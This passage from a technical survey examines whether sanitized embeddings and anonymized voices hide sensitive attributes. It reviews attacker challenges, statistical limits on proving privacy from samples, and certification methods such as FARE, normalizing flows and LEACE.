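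Attackers do much better when they train on data that has gone through the same sanitizer. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares six versions of real-time anonymization systems, including its own. Attackers trained on ordinary speech had error rates between 46.5% and 49.0%, so every version looked nearly perfect. Attackers trained on speech anonymized by the same system had error rates between 14.6% and 32.3%, and their advantage rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.35–0.71. Anyone who can run the anonymizer can produce such training data.

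Even retrained attackers can be too weak. The 2024 challenge used them from the start, with encouraging results. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had an error rate of at least 40% against six of the 36 submitted systems, and 49.5% against the best. The organizers then held a competition to attack three of their own baseline anonymization systems and four of the submissions that had scored above 40%.

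*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks submitted by eleven teams against seven voice anonymization systems. The best attacks lowered the error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, or by 25% to 44% of their original values. The attack that won against six of the seven systems adapted an existing speaker recognition network to the anonymized recordings. Stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the systems, so the original scores were a poor guide to which system was better.

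The organizers' accounts differ on how much protection remained. The 2025 report says the best systems still had error rates above 25%, and calls this moderate protection. The 2026 report says in one passage that error rates stayed at 20% or more, and in another that attacks brought the four leading submissions below 20%. Even an error rate of 25% gives the attacker an advantage of 0.50, and 20% gives 0.60.

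The attackers in the 2024 challenge were limited. They trained only on the anonymized speech provided, used one fixed network with untuned settings, and analyzed only the sound spectrum. Tomashenko and colleagues cite later work showing that the timing of a person's speech, such as how long they hold each sound, can still identify them after anonymization.

The words in a recording can also help an attacker. One team in the attacker competition trained its system on text alone with BERT, a language model, though this broke the rules because the team hadn't declared the model in advance. Most methods for recordings with sensitive content only remove names and similar details. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that an attacker may still work out the sensitive meaning from the surrounding words.

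*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, replaces the challenge's standard attacker with one built on a network trained on 94,000 hours of speech. The new attacker is trained further on 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices and then on the output of the system under test. On B5, one of the organizers' own anonymizers, the old attacker had an error rate of 34% in 2024, and the new one has an error rate of 21.3%. Some of this drop may be because the new test also includes pairs of a man and a woman, who are often easier to tell apart. On LiveAnon, the error rate falls from 32.3% under the 2024 rules to 18.0% under the 2026 ones.

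Hiding a speaker's identity also doesn't hide other facts about them. *VoxGuard* (2025) reports that simple attacks recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymized speech. Protection can also differ between women and men. Against one system in the 2024 challenge, the attacker's error rate was 34% for women and 20% for men, so the attacker's advantage over chance was nearly twice as large for men.

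### Where sanitizing reduced the leak

Some sanitizers have resisted later attacks fairly well. The best result in Song and Shmatikov's table is for pictures of places, where the task was to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones and the secret was the exact type of scene. The mutual-information method reduced the attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 2.3%, and the second attack raised it only to 3.1%. Task accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Part of the remaining leak is unavoidable, because knowing that a scene is indoors rules out beaches and forests. Klein and Nabi's sanitizer for celebrity photographs also resisted a larger attacker.

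The same mutual-information method did badly on another set of photographs, where the task was to recognize people and the secret was whether two faces came from the same picture. The sanitizer reduced task accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6%, while the attacker's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 82.0%, still well above the 68.5% expected by chance. Faces cut from the same photograph share lighting and background, which may be hard to remove without losing the face as well. A designer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one secret will work for another.

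For voices, the highest error rates come from systems that discard nearly everything except the words. The system that reached 49.5% in 2024 transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the transcript. The new recording keeps little of the speaker's emotion. A classifier that chose among four emotions was right 71% of the time on the original speech and 30.6% of the time on the anonymized version. The organizers left this system out of the attacker competition but included one that combined it with another method.

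Miao and colleagues report results for a similar system, BM3, in four languages against the stronger 2026 attacker. A related system, BM2, also rebuilds speech from a transcript but copies the pitch, loudness and timing of the original recording.

| Language | Error rate, BM2 | Error rate, BM3 | Words wrong, original speech | Words wrong, BM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.6% | 46.5% | 5.7% | 22.5% |
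| Spanish | 10.0% | 45.7% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| German | 12.1% | 47.3% | 5.9% | 31.3% |
| English | 8.5% | 22.7% | 6.3% | 13.6% |

Leaving out the original pitch, loudness and timing greatly weakens the attack in the first three languages, where even a strong attacker does only slightly better than chance. But a speech recognizer then gets many more words wrong, and an emotion classifier scores 24.8%, when guessing would give about 25%.

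BM3 works the same way in English but gives much less protection, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that the attacker was trained mainly on English, since the 9,000 hours of converted voices came from English audiobooks. If so, the French, Spanish and German results may partly reflect the attacker having less training on those languages, and one trained on converted voices in them might do better.

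## Why does a failed attack say little about the next attacker?

The 47% error rate for anonymized German voices describes one attacker, and another might do much better on the same recordings. Every attack test has this limitation. An attacker's success shows that Z leaks at least that much, but a privacy guarantee requires an upper bound on the leak.

### Lower and upper bounds

No trained attacker can have a greater advantage than the best possible attacker, so a trained attacker's advantage is only a lower bound on the leak. If a classifier infers ethnicity with an advantage of 0.30, the leak is at least 0.30. If another classifier has an advantage of only 0.02, the leak is at least 0.02, but the encoder could still reveal ethnicity completely.

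Attacks can therefore refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one. Suppose a company says that its encoder satisfies local DP at ε = 1, which would limit every attacker's balanced accuracy to 73.1%. An attacker that reaches 80% proves the claim false. If a hundred attackers reach only 52%, the claim could still be false, because another attacker might exceed the limit.

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of a fixed attacker's accuracy, but the estimate applies only to that attacker. With 10,000 test vectors, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

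The inequality points the same way in bits. An attacker's loss L_S can't be lower than H(S|Z). Subtracting both from H(S) gives

H(S) − L_S ≤ I(S;Z)

so an attacker's loss also gives only a minimum for the leak.

### Treating an attacker's loss as the true uncertainty

This matters for the theorem that every attacker's error rate is at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the conditional entropy H(S|Z). Zhao and colleagues can't be sure of finding the true H for a neural network, so their experiments use a trained attacker's loss instead, which can make the guaranteed minimum too high.

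Suppose the trained attacker has a loss of 0.9 bits. The formula then gives a minimum error of 16%. But if the true value of H is 0.3 bits, the theorem guarantees a minimum error of only 3.5%. Another attacker could then have an error rate of about 5%, for example if the groups are equally common and Z indicates the correct value of S for 94.7% of people and the wrong value for everyone else.

In the experiments, the attackers' error rates were above the calculated minimum for every learned representation, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are valid. But this result was almost certain in advance. Suppose an attacker's probabilities are accurate, so that 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of S = 1 do have S = 1. Its loss then equals the conditional entropy of S given its own output. Applying the theorem to that output shows that the attacker's error rate can't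 fall below the calculated minimum, however much a better attacker could learn from Z.

*RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025) states the inequality backwards. Its system trains an object detector for self-driving cars on images from several owners who don't pool their data, and uses gradient reversal to hide the skin tone of the people in them. An appendix states that an attacker's loss is at most H(S|Z), which would make H(S) − L_S an upper bound on the leak. In fact, a weak attacker's loss is higher than H(S|Z). If the ten skin-tone levels in the data were equally common, H(S) would be 3.32 bits. An attacker's loss of 3 bits would then mean the leak is at least 0.32 bits, but the paper's formula puts it at no more than 0.32 bits.

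Wasif and colleagues then use Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to error rates, to argue that when the leak is small, every attacker's accuracy must be close to chance. The form they use never guarantees an error rate above zero for two groups. For ten groups and no leak, it guarantees only 70%, although every attacker would be wrong 90% of the time if the groups were equally common. They say that their method doesn't provide DP, and recommend monitoring the attacker's loss to meet a target for inference error. A high loss can't confirm that the encoder has met the target, although a low loss would show that it hasn't.

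*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) gets the direction of this inference right and lists the point among its corrections. The paper's system rewrites a prompt on the user's device before sending it to a language model in the cloud. In the paper's example, a 67-year-old who recently had a heart stent fitted wants advice about exercise. A local model tries to recover the sensitive details from the rewritten prompt, and the system sends that prompt only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the local model's success rate is at most 5%.

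Hu and colleagues prove that an attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on mutual information, and stress that such bounds "certify leakage, never safety". If a detail has 100 equally likely values and an attacker guesses it correctly 5% of the time, at least 0.06 of its 6.64 bits leak, but all 6.64 could. Hu and colleagues therefore base their case for safety instead on calibration against stronger attackers, a fixed rule that deletes declared identifiers such as names and account numbers, and human review of prompts that fail the check. In a test on 160 prompts, two strong attackers found no literal sensitive values in what the system released.

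### A secret that no sample reveals

For some distributions, a powerful enough attacker with enough data gets close to the best possible attacker, but a simple construction shows that this is not guaranteed in general.

Let R be a random string of 64 bits. It could come from noise that the phone adds, or from irrelevant details of the photograph such as the last digits of its pixel values. Let h be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible string, with a separate coin toss deciding each value in advance. The encoder releases

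Z = (R, S ⊕ h(R))

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Anyone who knows h can look up h(R), undo the last step and read S. The best possible attacker therefore has an advantage of 1.

Now suppose a tester has 100,000 vectors labelled with S but doesn't know h. From each labelled vector, the tester can work out the value of h for one string. That value is no help with any other string, and a new user's string will almost certainly be one the tester hasn't seen. To the tester, the last bit of Z looks like a coin toss unrelated to S. If the encoder instead released R and a fresh coin toss, Z would be independent of S, yet the samples would look exactly the same.

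A tester could distinguish the hidden function from fresh coin tosses only if a string repeated. With the hidden function, S and the last bit of Z would either match both times or differ both times, while with fresh coin tosses this would happen only half the time. But 100,000 samples contain about 5 billion pairs, and there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible strings, so the probability of any repeat is about 3 in 10 billion. A tester with billions of samples would start to see repeats, but with a 128-bit string they would again be very unlikely.

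So no procedure based only on samples can give a useful upper bound for all distributions. Suppose a procedure uses the 100,000 samples to compute an upper limit on the best attacker's advantage, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution. For the hidden-function encoder, the only correct limit is 1, so the procedure must output 1 at least 95% of the time. An encoder that releases coin tosses produces the same samples, except in the 3-in-10-billion case, so the procedure must also output 1 about 95% of the time for an encoder that leaks nothing.

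Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a function as patternless as h. But adversarial training rewards an encoder for any encoding that its training-time attacker can't recover S from, even if S is still there. The construction also limits only testers who rely on samples, and someone who can examine how the encoder works might find h in it.

### Related limits in statistics

Statisticians call the best possible attacker's error rate the Bayes error. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, prove that no method of estimating it has a guaranteed speed of convergence without assumptions about the distribution. For any estimator and any sequence of error sizes that shrinks towards zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the estimator's average error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many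 sample sizes. An estimator may eventually approach the right answer, but the tester can't tell how much data that will take.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* proves a similar limit for encoders that add no noise. In the worst case, an attacker trained on n samples falls short of the best possible attacker's advantage by at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ on average. Here I is the chi-squared information between X and Z, another measure of how strongly they depend on each other. If the encoder produces K different vectors equally often, I is K − 1. With a million vectors and 100,000 samples, the shortfall can be 0.90, because about 90% of new users have a vector the attacker has never seen. For an encoder that never gives two inputs the same vector, there are distributions where the best possible attacker has an advantage of 1 and every trained attacker has an advantage of 0.

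Even tests of whether Z and S are related at all have this problem. *BET on Independence* (2016) constructs pairs of variables whose relationship has an ever finer fractal pattern. The variables are far from independent, but many standard tests fail to detect the dependence. For any fixed sample size, no test can reliably detect every relationship of a given strength. *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (2020) proves a similar result with a different measure of strength.

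Estimating the Bayes error takes a lot of data even for well-behaved distributions. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025), getting the 95% confidence range below 5% took at least 1,000 samples per class, and 2,500 when each data point had only four features, compared with 128 in a FaceNet vector. As the number of features grew, other estimators became more accurate than one based on nearest neighbours, but they still missed this target.

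Large mutual information is also hard to bound from below. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound calculated from N samples, if it holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 100,000 samples, this is about 40 bits. If a face vector's 128 numbers take up 32 bits each, the vector could carry up to 4,096 bits about the photograph, so such a bound would almost never prove more than about 1% of the largest possible leak. This limit doesn't affect a one-bit secret, where a successful attacker can prove the whole leak.

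The explanation is again that a sample can leave out rare events, which can dominate the averages that some estimators use. An event with a probability of 1/N is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator of mutual information, needs only a manageable number of samples. They propose another estimator that worked better in their tests when the mutual information was large, but its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

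### Assumptions that make an upper bound possible

All these results allow any distribution, so a designer can avoid their limits by restricting what the encoder may release. If Z can take only 1,000 values and all of them are common, 100,000 samples contain each value about 100 times, which is enough for the tester to estimate how often that value occurs in each group.

Noise also helps, because it destroys fine detail that a sample could miss. Suppose the phone flips each bit of R in the hidden-function encoder with 5% probability before releasing it. All 64 bits stay unchanged only 3.8% of the time, and h gives an unrelated value for any other string, so even someone who knows h has an advantage of less than 0.05. Other designs use encoders whose densities p₁ and p₀ the designer can calculate, or use local DP, whose proof relies on the noise and needs no samples.

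Another approach is to assume that the relationship between Z and S is smooth, so that similar vectors have similar probabilities of S = 1. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) studies the related problem of predicting a number, such as a person's age. It shows that no estimate of the smallest possible error converges quickly for every distribution, then studies two estimators for smooth relationships. The weakness is that a designer can add noise or restrict the outputs to a short list, but can't ensure that ethnicity varies smoothly with a neural network's vectors.

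### Attackers with limited computing power

The designer can also restrict the attacker. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that an observer can use. Let H_V(S|Z) be the lowest average logarithmic penalty that any method in V achieves when it sees Z, and H_V(S) the lowest without Z. The usable information is

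I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower. For example, a short version of the hidden-function encoder outputs Z = (r, S ⊕ r), where r is one random bit and the two groups are equally common. The best logistic regression predicts a 50% chance of S = 1 for everyone, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. It is one bit for small neural networks, which can combine the two bits of Z to recover S. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that store a label in a highly nonlinear form.

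Even when usable information is zero, an equally simple attacker can sometimes guess well. In this example, an attacker who guesses "1" unless both bits of Z are 0 is right 75% of the time. A linear classifier can apply this rule by adding the two bits and comparing the total with a threshold. Usable information doesn't reflect this accuracy because a logistic regression that imitated the rule would be confidently wrong about some people, and the logarithmic penalty for such errors is large.

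A tester can put an upper bound on usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that if V isn't too complex, the value measured on N samples is close to the true one. The margin of error has one term for the complexity of V and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If every prediction stays between 1% and 99%, the second term is 0.11 bits for 100,000 samples at 95% confidence. For the bound to hold, the tester also has to find the best method in V for those samples. Training can do this for logistic regression, but it may miss the best neural network.

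The bound covers only V, however, and an attacker can use a method outside V by processing the vector first. Processing can't increase mutual information or weaken a DP guarantee, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which turns text that a language program can't use into text that it can. Song and Shmatikov's second attack similarly converted sanitized vectors into a more readable form before classifying them.

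### The comparison with encryption

Encryption seems to undermine the demand for protection against the best possible attacker. An attacker with unlimited computing power can recover an RSA-encrypted message using the public key, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any secret as the original message does. People still use encryption, which suggests that a sanitizer might also be acceptable if only an unrealistically powerful attacker could defeat it.

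RSA relies on the precise assumption that a mathematical problem related to factoring large numbers is hard to solve. That assumption could still turn out to be false, but researchers have attacked the problem in public for decades, can estimate the work needed to solve it, and can choose longer keys to increase that work. For a learned sanitizer, nobody has identified a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to read S from Z, so the designer can't estimate the work required or choose a setting that doubles it.

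Encryption also has a key that the attacker doesn't have. In the hidden-function example, h acts as the key. But the encoder has to contain h, and an attacker can study the copy of the encoder on any user's phone.

Carlini and colleagues prove that useful encodings can't match the privacy of encryption. They consider a scheme that encodes a training set and lets anyone train a model on the encoded data. If the model reaches even 51% accuracy, an attacker can choose two datasets of n labeled examples that differ only in one example's input, and do better than chance at guessing which one was encoded. The advantage is small, on the order of 1/n, but cryptographers require one that shrinks much faster.

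A second theorem gives a much stronger attack on single encoded examples when the encoding supports many unrelated yes-or-no tasks. Suppose models can predict the answers to 1,000 such questions from an encoded photograph with 60% accuracy, and the attacker wants to know which of two photographs was encoded. The two photographs should differ on about 500 of the questions. On those, the predictions should match the correct photograph about 300 times and the other about 200 times. If the errors are mostly independent, the attacker can easily identify the correct photograph. The argument is weaker for an encoder that serves only a smile detector, because it supports fewer tasks than a general-purpose embedding.

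Cryptography can let a server compute an answer without seeing the data, but Carlini and colleagues note that this adds a lot of computation and communication. Wasif and colleagues point out that it protects only the computation and doesn't limit what someone can infer from the result.

### What can change after release

A company can replace its sanitizer when someone publishes a better attack, but this protects only the vectors that phones send afterwards. Anyone who kept the old vectors can run the new attack on them. Users can't take those vectors back, and they can't change their face or ethnicity as they might a leaked password.

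*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Hong, 2021) shows how this favours the attacker. It studies Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that slightly alter photographs before people post them online, so that facial recognition models trained on the altered pictures will fail to recognize those people later. Each picture is altered only once, but the alteration has to fool every future model. Someone who collects the pictures can wait for computer vision to improve, even without knowing about the tools. Someone who can run a tool can train a model that resists its alterations, or detect which pictures contain them. A stored vector has the same problem, although these tools try to mislead a model rather than hide an attribute.

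New data can damage privacy as much as new models can. The earlier bit that combined ethnicity with whether a photograph was taken indoors is useless to an attacker who doesn't know whether it was indoors, but they might find out years later from a leaked photo archive.

Linking such sources is also becoming easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's Interviewer project with high precision, a task that would have taken a human investigator hours. They also built a method for matching people across two collections of ordinary text, whereas earlier attacks, such as the one on Netflix's film ratings, needed structured data. A language model extracts identity clues, a search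 over embeddings finds likely matches, and the model then reasons about the best candidates to remove false ones.

People may also come to regard other attributes as sensitive. Tests for ethnicity don't show whether the same vectors reveal a disease that doctors later learn to recognize from faces. This problem already exists for text, where the system by Hu and colleagues checks only the sensitive details that its own software finds. In one test, the software found about 95% of those in the annotated data. Hu and colleagues point out that no list of identifying details can be complete, because whether a detail identifies someone depends on what else the attacker knows.

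Local DP's limit on how far Z can shift the odds still holds under all these changes, but no comparable limit is known for a learned sanitizer.

### How limited are real attackers?

Defenders of learned sanitizers can reply that nobody faces the best possible attacker. Real attackers have limited money and time, and most want something easier to get than one user's ethnicity. A sanitizer that defeats low-effort attacks may stop a curious employee or make mass profiling unprofitable. Cryptographers also assume limits on attackers, and natural data probably contain nothing as contrived as the hidden function.

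A failed attack is some evidence of privacy. Suppose an auditor thinks that 80% of encoders of a certain kind leak seriously, and has an attack that detects 90% of serious leaks with no false positives. If the attack fails on a new encoder of that kind, the probability of a serious leak falls from 80% to 29%. It would fall further if other kinds of attack also failed, provided they tended to miss different leaks.

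The 90% detection rate is hard to justify because auditors can measure detection only on leaks they already know about, which excludes any leak that no current method can find. For the hidden-function encoder, the true detection rate is practically zero, so a failed attack should leave the auditor's estimate at 80%. Real encoders fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows where. There is reason for caution, because new attackers have recovered race from tweets and identity from voices after earlier attackers did little better than chance.

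The attacker in the smile app is also less limited than the reply assumes. The company that receives the vectors has the encoder, computing power and a commercial reason to profile its users, and it can store the vectors cheaply. Limits on skill and labour are also weakening. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on practical obscurity, the protection they have when an attack is too much work to attempt.

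The risk from future attackers depends on how long the information must stay private. A sanitizer that resists today's attackers may be good enough for a vector that could reveal where someone had lunch last week, because few people will care by the time a better attack appears. Ethnicity or an inherited disease stays sensitive for a lifetime, and the disease may be relevant to the person's children too.

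## Which guarantees can be proved for a representation?

A certificate is a proved upper limit on what every attacker in a stated class can infer from Z, together with the proof's assumptions and confidence level. The proof can cover attackers who don't exist yet, which matters for facts that stay sensitive for life. Samples alone can't give a useful limit for an unrestricted encoder, so researchers have compromised by restricting the encoder to a few possible outputs, assuming they know the data distribution, protecting against only simple attackers, or adding noise to every vector.

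### Few possible outputs

Several of these proofs come from research on fairness. A company that releases vectors wants to be sure that no customer can use them to treat two groups very differently, for example when approving loans. The usual measure is the demographic parity distance, the difference between the shares of the two groups that get a positive decision from a classifier g. This is the same quantity as the inference advantage, because a program that approves loans and an attacker who guesses ethnicity both turn Z into a 0 or a 1. A limit on the distance for every possible g therefore also limits every attacker's advantage.

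Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, obtain such a limit with an encoder that has only k possible outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by simple questions about their data, such as whether they are older than 24. Everyone who ends up in the same cell of the tree gets the same vector. The best attacker guesses, for each cell, whichever group is overrepresented there, so the designer only needs to know each cell's mix of groups. This is a matter of counting, with three allowances for an unlucky sample:

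1. The designer counts how many people in the sample belong to each group and calculates a confidence interval for each group's share of the population.
2. The designer does the same within each cell, using people whose data didn't train the encoder. The intervals are wide enough to hold for all k cells at once. Together with the first step, they give the highest score an attacker could get in each cell if both groups counted equally.
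3. The designer averages these scores over a third set of people and adds a margin, because the cells may not be exactly as common in the population as in that set.

The average is an upper limit on balanced accuracy. Doubling it and subtracting one gives an upper limit on the advantage. The error probabilities of the three steps add up to 5%, so both limits hold with 95% confidence.

The earlier toy example, in which Z takes the values a, b and c, is an encoder of this kind with k = 3. The best possible attacker against it has an advantage of 0.40. Suppose the two groups are equally common, the designer has 10,000 people for each step, and the steps have error probabilities of 1%, 3% and 1%. In a typical sample, the first step establishes only that each group makes up at least 48.7% of the population. In cell a, 83.3% of people have S = 1, but the confidence interval extends to about 85%.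 With similar margins for the other cells, the certified limit on the advantage is 0.48. With a million people for each step, it falls to 0.41.

Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a practical certificate. It must hold with high probability for the particular sample the designer collected, not just on average over possible samples. It must also hold for a sample of limited size. It must not depend on assumptions about the data's distribution, or on assumptions about the type of classifier someone might train on the vectors. Finally, researchers must show on real data that the limit is below 1, since a limit of 1 rules nothing out. For example, Zhao and colleagues' theorem on attackers' error rates doesn't meet the second requirement, because it needs the true conditional entropy.

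They tested the method on Health, a set of patient records, with age as the sensitive attribute. With one encoder, a neural network reached 79.3% accuracy on the task. Its decisions differed between the age groups by 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit on this gap was 39.1 points. No attacker could therefore guess the age group with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers of various types on the same vectors, half of them to make the gap as large as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, so measuring only that network had understated the possible gap.

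The limits were much looser when the researchers used the encoders for five new medical prediction tasks. For classifiers with a measured gap of at most 0.20, the certified limits ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. A limit of 0.73 allows a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. A classifier that predicts a disease may use little of the information about age in Z, but the certificate also has to cover an attacker who uses Z only to predict age, so the limits aren't necessarily higher than they need to be.

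Decision trees suit tables of data better than photographs, but the counting procedure works for any encoder with few outputs. A company could process a photograph with a neural network, then replace the result with the nearest of 100 fixed vectors. It is hard to choose outputs that are useful and reveal little. Jovanović and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering, and warn that methods that ignore the sensitive attribute when forming the cells are likely to give poor results.

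The certificate is also an average over people. If everyone in a rare cell has S = 1, the cell adds little to the overall advantage, but an attacker can infer S for each person in it. The proof assumes that the attacker has only one vector per person and no other information, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who also knows whether the photograph was taken indoors.

The people in the sample must also resemble the people who use the app. The limit still holds if one ethnic group becomes more common among users but its members' photographs fall into the same cells as before, because the advantage depends only on how each group is spread over the cells. But the company has to count again if the app launches in a country where people in the same group take different kinds of photographs.

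### A certificate for neural encoders?

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction to a few cells and lets the designer choose both the limit on the gap and the confidence level. Its method trains a neural encoder, trains an attacker on the encoder's vectors, and measures the attacker's advantage on people whose data it has set aside. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below the chosen limit, the method returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test a second encoder on the same people, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

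Luo and colleagues trained encoders 20 times for each setting on three datasets, at a confidence level of 90%. The gap exceeded the chosen limit in at most 10% of runs, as guaranteed. The six methods they compared with theirs either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less accurately. The guarantees of FARE, the tree method, also held, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the limit the designer wanted.

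The theorem assumes the best possible attacker, but the method uses a trained network. The confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test subjects, but not for the possibility that a better attacker exists. The earlier encoder that hides S behind a random function would almost certainly pass the test, although the best possible attacker has an advantage of 1 against it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that later work might remove it. They also examined limits that don't depend on a trained attacker, but found them too loose to be useful.

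For an ordinary neural encoder, the method provides a carefully run attack test rather than a limit on what any attacker could do. It also assumes that the test subjects are drawn independently from the population and that there are enough of them for a standard t-test. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the users' data to future work.

### Known densities

If a designer knew the densities p₁ and p₀ of Z in the two groups, they could calculate the best attacker's advantage directly. Balunović and colleagues make this possible with normalizing flows, which are neural networks built to be invertible. Each vector then comes from exactly one input, so the density of Z follows from the density of X:

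log p_Z(z) = log p_X(f⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹/∂z|

The last term accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses space near z. The method uses a separate flow for each group and trains the two flows so that their outputs have similar distributions.

In one example, an encoder can hide S, the group a person belongs to, without harming the task. Each person is a point with two coordinates. One group clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the task is to say whether the two coordinates have the same sign. If the encoder leaves the first group's points alone and reverses both signs for the second group, the groups become indistinguishable and every answer to the task stays the same. Adversarial training rarely found such a solution in 100 attempts.

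To measure the remaining leak, the designer draws samples from each group's density, encodes them, and counts how often the best attacker guesses "1" in each group. About 87,000 samples per group give a margin of error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The samples can come from a model of the density, so the designer can draw as many as needed.

On Adult, a dataset of census records, the calculated upper limit on any attacker's accuracy was 61.1%, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. Balunović and colleagues also trained sanitizers with three earlier adversarial methods and then attacked them. For the maximum-entropy method of Roy and Boddeti, attackers of the type used in training were right 50.0% of the time, but one that first applied simple preprocessing to the vectors was right 85.2% of the time.

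The guarantee depends on how accurately each group's density is estimated. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of e from the truth, the true advantage can exceed the calculated one by up to 2e. The Adult limit corresponds to an advantage of 0.22, so an error of 0.1 in each group's density would raise the limit to 0.42. Balunović and colleagues concede that they often can't calculate this error, although none of the attackers they trained exceeded their limits. They also simplified the data to make the densities easier to estimate. Jovanović and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later objected that proving a density estimate accurate requires restrictive assumptions, such as smoothness. Nobody has a density estimate for face photographs that could support a proof.

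The method has two further problems for the smile app. First, the phone needs the user's ethnicity to choose the right flow. Second, both flows are invertible, so anyone with a copy of them can turn Z back into two candidate photographs, one for each group. One of these is the original, and an attacker who learns the user's ethnicity from another source can tell which one it is.

A designer who knew the distributions might not have to give up much information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that, when the inputs come from a finite list and no input occurs in both groups, a representation that reveals nothing about S can keep at most H(X|S) bits about X. In this setting X determines S, so H(X|S) is H(X) − H(S), and hiding a binary attribute need not remove more than one bit if the encoder can reach the limit. Some distributions don't allow the encoder to reach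 it, but when they do, the main obstacle is that the designer doesn't know the distributions.

### Stopping only linear attackers

Concept erasure removes an attribute from the vectors an existing network produces, without retraining the network. *LEACE* (2023) introduces one such method, least-squares concept erasure, and proves a guarantee against linear attackers, which predict from a weighted sum of the coordinates.

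By the theorem, linear attackers can't do better than someone who ignores the vector if and only if both groups have the same average vector. The "if" direction follows from linearity and convexity. A linear attacker's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average vector. For a convex loss, such as the logarithmic penalty, the average loss over the group is at least the loss from making that average prediction for everyone. If both groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average prediction, so the attacker would do at least as well by making that one prediction for everybody.

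LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. Let v be the original vector, μ the average over everyone, d the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For a binary attribute, and if Σ is invertible, the released vector is

z = v − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

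The fraction measures how far v lies along d, the direction that separates the groups. Its average is exactly 1 higher when S = 1, so subtracting the fraction times d from v removes the whole difference between the group averages.

Even for linear attackers, the guarantee covers convex losses, not the share of correct guesses. The earlier example Z = (r, S ⊕ r) has mean (0.5, 0.5) for both values of S, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, but a linear rule can still guess S correctly 75% of the time.

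*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on celebrity photographs with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. The measure is AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person with the secret attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear attacker had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers had AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, because averages in a sample differ slightly from those in the population. Small neural networks had AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903.

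He and colleagues also prove that LEACE's goal conflicts with a useful release when the task and the secret are related. Suppose smiling is more common among people with S = 1, so a linear score that detects smiling is higher on average in that group. Erasure makes the two groups' averages equal, so the score must differ between the groups for people with the same expression. For example, it may be lower for smiling people with S = 1 than for smiling people with S = 0. Anyone who knows that a user is smiling can then learn something about S from the score.

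This happened with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the secret was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess whether the patient had a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the vector still revealed treatment that the diagnosis did not. When He and colleagues gave an attacker both the vector and the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared a diagnosis, the attacker scored 0.771. An attacker who had only the vector scored 0.804, which is below 0.886 and could wrongly suggest that the vector adds nothing to the diagnosis.

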